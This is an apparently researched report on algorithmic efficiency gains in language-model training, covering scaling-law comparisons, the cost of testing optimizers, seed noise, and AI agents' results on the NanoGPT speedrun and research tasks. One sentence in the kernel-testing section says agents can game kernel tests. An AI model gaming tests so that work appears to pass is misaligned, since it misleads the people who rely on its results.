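**old method: L − E = a × C^(−p)**

**new method: L − E = b × C^(−q)**

The new method matches the old one's loss at the compute X for which b × X^(−q) = a × C^(−p). Solving for X and dividing C by it gives the CEG:

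**f(C) = C / X = (a / b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)**

If p equals q, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the lines for the two methods are then parallel. If q is larger, the new method's line is steeper, and its advantage grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues measured such lines for the Transformer and its predecessor, the LSTM. They trained both at a range of sizes on the same web text and took E to be 1.9. The LSTM's line has a = 39.7 and p = 0.067, and the modern Transformer's has b = 86.2 and q = 0.093. Putting these rounded values into the formula gives f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

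| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 93 |
| 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340 |

Only the top of this table is close to the experiments' budgets. Gundlach and colleagues report the same pattern by level of loss, with the gain rising from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. At the budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, they estimate a gain of about 77.

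When gains depend on scale, a multiplier also needs a label for which model's compute it refers to. A Transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP using 340 times less compute. But an LSTM would need about 3,200 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, because it would have to reach a higher level of performance and it improves more slowly with added compute.

### Small improvements that overlap

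Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested had small effects. They swapped one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | CEG |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A modern optimizer (AdamW) instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
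| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the network's nonlinear function | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains from separate tests overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with four 2017-style components. Based on the separate tests, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9.

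They suggest that removing a component from a modern network harms it more than it would have in 2017, because the remaining parts are poorly suited to working without that component. The size of the overlap is less certain than its existence. Reading the gains off individual training runs instead of fitted lines changes the 1.33 to 2.7 and the 7.9 to 5.9.

The modern and retro Transformers have nearly the same slope, 0.093 and 0.089, so Gundlach and colleagues treat these changes as scale-invariant. That is a reasonable reading of small experiments, but the difference of 0.004 could also be real. If it were and it persisted, the 1.33 would grow to about 2 at 2023 budgets.

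### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, a rule that became known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Later work traced Kaplan's error to his use of small networks, his omission of some parameters from the count, and a warm-up period that stayed the same length in short and long runs.

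Under the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, Kaplan's rule uses 10^23 FLOP to train a network of about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens, while their version of the Chinchilla rule trains one of 15 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's scaling law predicts a loss of 2.12 for the larger network and 2.00 for the smaller one. The Chinchilla rule would reach a loss of 2.12 with about a seventh of the compute.

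This gain grows with scale. The two rules nearly coincide around 10^19 FLOP, so switching saves almost nothing there. The formula gives a gain of a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimated the saving at a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time.

All of this assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly and then switched. For many models, nobody outside the company knows how the developers chose the size, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

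### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues then asked how much of the 22,000 they could account for. They used a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which lies on the trend for notable models in 2023, though the largest runs used more.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | Yes |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | Yes |
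| Newer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | Treated as constant |
| Total | 3,360 | |

The two scale-dependent changes multiply to 1,309, which is 88% of 3,360 on a logarithmic scale. Logarithms are the fair way to divide up a product because a factor of 10 counts the same wherever it comes in the sequence.

The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens might explain most of it. Rough estimates in the literature put the gain from data at up to a factor of 3 and the gain from splitting text at about 1.7. Close agreement between the two totals wouldn't prove much, because both are extrapolations.

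With a small compute budget of 10^16 FLOP, however, progress over the whole period could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law implies for hardware over ten years.

Whether learning efficiency appears to improve can depend on the choice of reference model. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing its design, using 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, assuming the gain from experts is constant.

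### How well the extrapolation holds up

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The headline result relies on extrapolating the scaling trends to nearly five orders of magnitude more compute.

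Small errors in slope can change the total a great deal over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The share from the two scale-dependent changes stayed above half, so that conclusion is less sensitive to these errors than the total is. The total also differs between versions of the paper, and the abstract published for the ICML conference gives 6,930.

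The LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues tested may have been weaker than necessary. They used a single layer, which beat two layers in their tests, and left out later variants. During training, the error signal travelled back through at most 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from all 128. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so a better recipe might steepen the LSTM's scaling line. The LSTM's descendants were competitive with a Transformer in Beck and colleagues' tests, so the steep penalty evidently applies to the LSTM of a decade ago and not to every network with a running memory.

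On the other hand, the experiment may understate the gain because it used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers tend to do relatively better on long passages.

Historical data can't settle whether the gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at only 8.4 for 10^22 FLOP and 9.6 for 10^25, compared with hundreds in the reconstruction. But their formula assumed that Transformers reduce loss by a fixed percentage and have the same slopes as other networks, which all but rules out a gain that grows quickly with scale. The versions they tried with changing slopes fitted the data about as well. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 for the Transformer to Ho and colleagues, but it comes from Hernandez and Brown's comparison of translation systems.

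*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) provides independent support. Its authors, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, had proposed that the gains from major architecture changes depend on scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues, they estimated that moving from LSTM to Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. The fitted lines give a factor of 49 if the LSTM has that budget, but more than 200 if the Transformer does. For smaller components such as rotary encoding, Sanderson and colleagues found gains of about 1.7, slightly above the 1.44 in the later experiments. Other evidence is mixed. One study of speech models found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs, while other studies found that changing the architecture hardly altered the slope.

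### Mixture-of-experts and data at larger scales

The reconstruction treats the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, a figure that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier comparisons. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two newer papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates can't both be right if the gain grows with compute, because the larger one is for the smaller budget.

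If the gain at 2023 budgets was 7, the reconstructed total rises to about 11,800 and the share from scale-dependent changes to 97%.

Other gains may shrink as training runs grow. Forethought also cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering data helps at small compute budgets but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. This fits Patel and Han's suspicion that large networks can handle low-quality text. If the paper is right, the 12-fold gain from data at 10^19 FLOP could be much smaller for a frontier model, while the gains from architecture could be much larger.

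Scale can't explain all of the gains. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Post-training

Measurements of prediction error during pretraining also leave out later training. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach it to reason at length before it replies. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run.

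The gain from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already gets right some of the time, so a model that never solves a problem can't learn from it. Forethought cites findings that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and considers scale dependence likely but unproven. Nobody has published a curve of CEG against compute for reinforcement learning like the one for the LSTM and the Transformer.

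## Why is a faster kernel cheaper to check than a better learning algorithm?

A faster kernel has to produce the same numbers as the old one in less time, and a test program can check both within seconds on one GPU. A better learning algorithm produces a different network, so researchers have no correct output to compare it with. They have to train networks with both methods, see which predicts better, and estimate whether the advantage would hold in a much larger run.

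### The two tests

A kernel test checks that the new kernel's outputs match a reference within a set tolerance, then times the kernel. A typical kernel runs in milliseconds or less, so the test can repeat it many times and average out most of the noise. The test can also use the exact matrix sizes from a frontier model, since each GPU in a large run handles only a small piece of the model.

Testing a learning change, such as a new optimizer, takes much longer:

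1. The researcher tunes the baseline (the old method) by training the same network with several values of its settings, especially the learning rate.
2. The new method gets the same amount of tuning, because its best settings may be different.
3. Both methods train with several random seeds, which determine the network's starting parameters and the order of the text.
4. The researcher repeats the comparison at several network sizes.
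5. From those results, the researcher forecasts the gain at the size the company wants to train.

The only sure way to check the forecast is to train at that size.

### What one comparison costs

Suppose the network has 1.2 billion parameters and trains on 24 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, the usual reading of the Chinchilla rule. By the rule of six, training takes 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. An H100 at 40% MFU performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so one run takes about 120 hours. Comparing two methods at five learning rates, with three seeds per rate, takes 30 runs.

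| Test | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Kernel check lasting 10 seconds | 0.003 |
| One run at 1.2 billion parameters | 120 |
| All 30 runs | 3,600 |
| The same 30 runs at 130, 300 and 520 million parameters as well | 4,600 in total |
| One run at 70 billion parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter | 410,000 |

At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the 30 runs cost roughly $5,500 to $11,000. The same GPU time would be enough for 1.3 million kernel checks. A frontier company can easily afford one 30-run comparison, but a hundred would take almost as much GPU time as training the 70-billion-parameter model.

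A researcher could save compute by trying each learning rate with one seed and repeating only the best setting with two more. This cuts the 30 runs to 14, but the choice of learning rate then depends partly on luck.

### How tuning shrinks a gain

Optimizers show why the baseline needs so much care. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, scales the change to each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust the whole update together. Several papers have claimed that new optimizers train networks twice as fast as AdamW.

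*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these papers used a poorly tuned baseline. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter network, so a new optimizer could look twice as fast as a poorly tuned AdamW without being better. Using identical settings for both methods isn't fair either, because the best values can differ. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly each step shrinks the parameters towards zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the optimizer Lion.

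One study tuned AdamW and ten alternatives by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until nothing helped. It then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival's loss. AdamW never needed more than 1.4 times as many. For Muon and SOAP, the ratio fell from about 1.3 on the smallest networks to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the lower loss no longer led to better results on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%.

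These factors measure tokens, not time. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good programming can keep the extra computation below 10% per step. An overhead near 10% would cancel nearly all of a 1.1-fold gain.

A follow-up, *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026), shows the effect of tuning even more clearly. It tested a version of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both methods shared the same settings, ordinary Muon appeared to need 1.52 times as much compute as the new version. After Xin tuned both, it needed 1.03 times as much. The networks had at most 15 million active parameters, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large models.

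### Data, time and ease of use

The best optimizer also depends on whether the researcher wants to save data or training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two small image classifiers, using five pairs of runs with matched seeds for each model. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when both optimizers processed the same data. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language. Muon's calculations took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW's.

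These were tiny networks with unoptimized kernels. The overhead is much smaller in large runs, but it doesn't always disappear. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon made more progress per step on image-generation networks of up to 15 billion parameters, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, measures training time directly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes a "cycle of hype and abandonment" for new methods that the benchmark is meant to end. Each entry trains networks for nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and language modelling, on the same hardware until they reach a fixed quality. In the latest round, each entry had to use one group of settings for all nine tasks. The time limits for a single pass through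 the tasks add up to 111 hours on four A100 GPUs.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 contest entries. Schedule-Free AdamW, a variant of AdamW, came first, and an entry equivalent to well-tuned AdamW came second. Muon came sixth, but it would have come first if the quality targets had been 12% easier. Another version of the winning method, written with different software, came fifth, so rankings in even a carefully designed contest depend on the program as well as the algorithm.

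### Does Muon's advantage shrink with size?

Wen and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Later work suggests this forecast was too pessimistic.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted both the learning rate and weight decay as the network grew, and found that Muon and SOAP kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times, close to the earlier result.

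The 2025 benchmark didn't adjust Muon's weight decay for model size. A full search at 1.2 billion parameters checked the extrapolated settings, but only for AdamW. Muon may therefore have been the poorly tuned method in the largest comparison. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) also point to weight decay in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. When they held the overall size of each parameter matrix constant instead, Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%.

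NVIDIA tested Muon at a much larger scale in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), training a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with twice the batch size. Its average score was higher on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). However, Khona and colleagues used the same weight decay for both optimizers and converted the learning rate by a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for Muon. One run of this size takes about 34,000 H100-hours at 40% MFU, so 30 runs would take about a million H100-hours.

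Muon's advantage seems real, but its size is still uncertain. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) estimates that Muon reduces compute by a factor of 1.55, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.63. That interval excludes both 1.1 and 1.4 because it covers only the uncertainty in fitting a curve to the runs, not differences in tuning, data and batch size, which probably matter more.

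### Random seeds and lucky winners

Two training runs with identical settings but different seeds end with slightly different losses, and their test scores can differ much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy among eight 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when all eight saw the text in the same order.

Many researchers can't afford the repeated training runs needed to measure this noise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses only single runs. As a check, it repeated the last tenth of one run with three sets of text, and the average score varied by only 0.1 percentage points. The three versions shared the first 90% of training, so full runs would probably have differed more. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a full test with five seeds for each of two datasets, but only on its smallest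 model.

Noise becomes a bigger problem when an automated researcher tries hundreds of changes and keeps the best. Xin measured seed noise of about 0.0010 bits per byte, a unit of prediction error. If an agent tests 100 useless changes and each result varies randomly with this standard deviation, the luckiest change will look better than the baseline by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, or 0.0025 bits per byte. That is almost exactly the real improvement Xin found after tuning, which was equivalent to using 3% less compute.

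Now suppose that five of the 100 changes do help. A test that detects 80% of real gains and wrongly accepts 5% of useless changes would pass four real gains and about five false ones, so more than half of the agent's discoveries would be wrong. Retesting all nine with new seeds would leave about three real gains and usually no false ones.

When a learning algorithm's gain is half as large, detecting it takes four times as many training runs, because averaging over four seeds only halves the noise. A search over kernels also tends to select lucky timings, but timing the winner again takes almost no time.

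### What a quick kernel test can miss

Agents can game kernel tests, but a kernel written in good faith can also pass despite an error. If a kernel fails on one input in a million, a test with 1,000 random inputs has a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. Training a 100-layer model for 100,000 steps uses the kernel at least 10 million times, so it would hit the fault about ten times.

Small errors can also build up. A kernel that makes every parameter 0.001% too small at each step would pass a test with a tolerance of 1%. Over 100,000 steps, the parameters would shrink by 63% if nothing corrected them.

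Some numerical problems appear only late in training. Agrusa and colleagues' 4-bit run, for example, diverged after 300 billion tokens. Reaching that point took about 80 times as much arithmetic as the 1.2-billion-parameter run in the cost example. A kernel that changes precision therefore needs some of the same expensive tests as a new learning algorithm.

Engineers can avoid most of the work of checking a new kernel when it does the same calculation at the same precision as the old one. They can compare the outputs of both kernels with those of a slower, high-precision version. If the new kernel's errors are no larger than the old one's and aren't consistently too high or too low, the new kernel is unlikely to harm training.

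### Making learning tests cheaper

Researchers reduce the compute needed to test learning algorithms by running most of the tests on small networks. In a scaling ladder, they train a series of networks of increasing size with the same recipe. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, doubling a network's size quadruples its training compute. If each network is twice the size of the one before, all the smaller networks together therefore use only about a third as much compute as the largest.

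The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a ladder that covers four orders of magnitude in compute. Reflection's engineers tuned the lower rungs extensively and used the results to fit a formula for the rest:

**best peak learning rate = c × N^(−α) × D^(−β) × B^γ**

N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and B the batch size. The full-size model performed as predicted from the ladder.

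Maximal update parameterization (muP) derives part of such a formula from theory. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs. With AdamW, every parameter changes by roughly the learning rate at each step, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. Doubling the layer's width therefore doubles the change in its output, so muP halves the learning rate. Muon controls the size of the whole update, so its learning rate for square layers can stay the same as they widen.

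A researcher can then tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with 190 million parameters takes about a fiftieth of the compute needed for one with 1.4 billion. Qiu and colleagues tuned their optimizers at the smaller size and checked that doubling or halving the settings didn't help at the larger ones. They found that muP works less well for some optimizers at realistic widths, and recommend extra checks when width grows more than tenfold.

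A third shortcut is to stop unpromising runs early. This works for changes that fail badly, but when methods perform similarly, their ranking often changes near the end of training, as the learning rate falls. Wen and colleagues saw optimizers overtake one another several times during this phase, and *ArchSpace* (2026) reports similar changes in the ranking of training recipes. The improved version of Muon with constant matrix sizes starts slightly behind ordinary Muon, so an early cutoff could have eliminated it.

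Better measurements can help too. *DataDecide* (2025) tests how often small experiments pick the better of two datasets for a larger model. On programming tests, small models rarely solve anything, so their scores are almost useless for comparing datasets. When the researchers instead measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, the small experiments picked the better dataset about 80% of the time.

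### How scale dependence limits the shortcuts

A test on small networks predicts the gain on larger ones only if the gain stays the same or changes predictably with size. A small test would have missed the savings of switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, because they appear only at larger compute budgets.

A flaw can also become serious only in larger models. Khona and colleagues found that the standard version of SOAP made the loss oscillate in a 621-million-parameter model, which then recovered. The same flaw made training diverge at 8 billion parameters.

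A ladder can show that a gain changes with scale, but extrapolating far beyond it magnifies measurement error. Suppose a researcher measures a method's compute-equivalent gain at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, with a 5% error each time, and draws a straight line on a logarithmic graph to predict the gain at 10^24. Even if the true trend is straight, the forecast's error is about 18%, which is too large to distinguish a real gain of 10% from no gain.

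Transferring settings between network sizes adds another error. Xin used the two smallest networks to predict the best settings for a third, and the predictions were too high for both methods. With settings tuned at the third size, the new method led by 0.0051 bits per byte. With predicted settings for both, it led by 0.0045, because the two errors mostly cancelled. The lead would have appeared to be 0.0065 if only the baseline had used predicted settings, and 0.0031 if only the new method had.

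## What have AI systems achieved in improving learning algorithms?

AI agents can now cut the training a small language model needs by 10% to 20%, even when people have already tuned the recipe. They do this mostly by adjusting settings and combining methods that people invented. In public experiments so far, no agent has found a new method whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did.

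### The NanoGPT speedrun

The longest public record of such improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The starting network has 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and has to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Contestants can change almost anything except the text. Karpathy's original program took 45 minutes in May 2024. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reports that by March 2026 the 77th record was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

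*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes each record. The table sorts the first 41 records, up to October 2025, by the kind of gain.

| Kind of gain | Largest examples (minutes before and after) | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Learning efficiency | Learning rate and rotary encoding (45 to 31.4), Muon (31.4 to 24.9), new skip connections (10.8 to 8.2) | 4.4× |
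| Both kinds in one record | Several changes to the network (22.3 to 15.2), a new attention program with longer texts (7.2 to 5.03) | 3.1× |
| Systems | Dividing Muon's work among the GPUs (15.2 to 13.1), a newer version of PyTorch (13.1 to 12.0) | 1.4× |

The boundaries are rough because the descriptions are only a few words long. But even if the mixed records were entirely systems gains, learning efficiency would still account for half of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale.

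Jordan reports that by January 2025, training took 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. That is 14 times less text, while training time had fallen about 15-fold, so the GPUs were processing tokens only about 12% faster than at the start. Systems work still mattered because some learning changes, such as Muon, added computation to each step.

The contest's speedup is also well beyond what systems gains alone could produce. By the rule of six, the original run took 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which eight H100s would need 15.7 minutes to perform at 100% MFU and 16-bit precision. The fifth record, in October 2024, beat this time, and the 77th was 11 times faster still.

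Changes to learning continued to contribute more than engineering after the easy improvements were gone. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), written by one of the record holders, lists the changes that cut the record from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By its rough estimates, changes to the network and its training saved a total of 19 seconds, and engineering saved 9 seconds.

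The rules normally require contestants to repeat a run often enough to show, at the 1% significance level, that its average loss is no higher than 3.28. They exempt pure systems changes, since these shouldn't affect the loss. Later tests found an average loss of 3.281 for two exempt records, and two others probably had the same problem. Jordan suspects the cause was a change he had made to the 8-bit arithmetic while retiming an earlier record, not the new records themselves.

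### Where the ideas came from

METR classified all 77 records by how original the idea behind each one was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new library or adapting a known technique, produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. Contestants took many of these ideas directly from papers and libraries. Ideas invented in the contest itself contributed a factor of 1.6. They include Muon, which developers of larger models later adopted for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

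An AI system shares credit with a person for four of the 77 records. Two are kernel improvements. The third, from the company Hiverge, changed the training code and the network's skip connections, and cut the time from 2.656 to 2.625 minutes. The fourth came from an AI system called Station, which raised the lowest learning rate and started training on shorter texts. Station also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of the attention settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

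METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, but found that recent human records chosen at random would look much the same. It doesn't know how many attempts failed or how much the human partners guided the work.

### Reproducing human records

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could repeat this progress. Each of the 19 tasks gives an agent the program for one record and asks it to match the next. The agent works either without help or with hints: pseudocode, a description in words, a miniature paper about the change, or a combination of these. The score is

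**share recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)**

For example, Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An agent that reached 28.8 minutes would have recovered 40% of that gain.

Without hints, none of the agents using models from early 2025 recovered more than 20% of the human gains on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode and at best 46% with all three hints. The hints often made DeepSeek-R1 worse, probably because it introduced bugs while trying to implement complicated changes.

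The agents also struggled to build on their own work. In a separate test, o3-mini had to start each task from the program it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first gain, 20% of the second and none of the third.

### Newer agents on the optimizer track

Newer models do much better on another track of the same contest. This track fixes the network and the data, so contestants can change only the optimizer, the starting parameters and related settings. The winner is the recipe that reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

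The AI company Prime Intellect ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on this track for two weeks (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours across about 10,000 runs. Opus reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990 at the time. Both built heavily on other contestants' submissions. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

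The agents weren't fully autonomous. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and Claude repeatedly stopped to ask for instructions. The agents made common research mistakes. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, which may have led them to reject good ideas. GPT-5.5 also stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down.

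Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 18 models worked without internet access. Each started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human submission, which was still awaiting review, needed 2,600. The table gives the best result for some of the models.

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
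| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

One step of Fable 5's recipe produced as much learning as 1.21 steps of the starting recipe, compared with 1.27 for the human record. These gains are modest, but the agent took less than nine days.

GPT-5.5 did far worse here than in the first experiment, which suggests that it had depended on other people's ideas there. But its best run here also lasted only about a day and had no human guidance, which may explain part of the gap. The agents had no internet access, but they had learned about many optimizers in training, so they didn't necessarily invent everything themselves. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs.

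Most of the models came up with similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models rejected an idea after one unlucky seed or a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. In 42 of about 100 runs, agents discovered that two training runs with the same seed differ slightly. Results vary much more between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller gains by testing both recipes on the same seed.

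### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, published in March 2026, is a much simpler system. An agent edits the file that defines a small network and its training recipe, then trains the network for five minutes. If the prediction error falls, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards the change. Schmid estimates in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that this allows about 12 experiments an hour. Both kinds of efficiency gain can lower the error, because the network can either get through more text in five minutes or learn more from the same amount of text.

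Karpathy let the agent work on nanochat, his GPT-2 training program, for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. One change was to regularize the value embeddings, an extra set of numbers that feeds into attention. Regularization keeps parameters from growing too large, and the program's human developers had not applied it to these embeddings.

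These gains carried over to a larger network, which matters because keeping the best of hundreds of tested changes can easily select for luck. The agent had worked with 12 layers, and Karpathy applied its 20 changes to a 24-layer version. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. For comparison, the new dataset that people had introduced just before had saved 27%. The larger network was still tiny by frontier standards, so the result is weak evidence about models a thousand times its size.

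Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes another automated system, which runs many lines of research in parallel. It cut the NanoGPT speedrun record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. In a test with a fixed training budget, it reached 0.9109 bits per byte, improving on the best community result of 0.9372. When it started from a plain Transformer with AdamW, it reached 0.9344, also slightly better than the community result.

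### Learning rules found by search

Automated searches produced new learning rules before agents like these existed. In 2023, Google researchers published Lion, an optimizer found by a program that repeatedly altered short pieces of optimizer code and tested the results. Lion uses only the sign of a running average of the gradients, so apart from weight decay it changes every parameter by the same amount at each step. It needs less memory than AdamW, but in Wen and colleagues' comparison, which included Lion, no optimizer beat AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4.

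In 2025, Google DeepMind's DiscoRL found a rule for reinforcement learning. The rule was encoded in a neural network that determined how a population of game-playing agents learned, and the system adjusted that network to make the agents learn better. The resulting rule outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari games and also worked on games not used in the search.

These examples show that a machine can find a learning rule that people hadn't written down. But people chose the problem, the building blocks and the measure of success, and neither result established a large gain in pretraining frontier language models.

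### Can agents judge research?

The speedrun gives an agent its goal. In most research, someone also has to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' ability to make such decisions, using two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agent's work.

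The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They spent less than half their budget for model use, although the papers never met the bar for acceptance in the agents' own reviews. When those reviews revealed flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

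Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software gave similar results. Still, two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Neither model is the strongest now available, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Anthropic has more favourable evidence about smaller decisions. It compared the next steps its models and researchers chose during research sessions. The best model chose the better step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. This result is compatible with the rejections because choosing a good next step is easier than recognizing that a whole project has failed.

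### The companies' own measures

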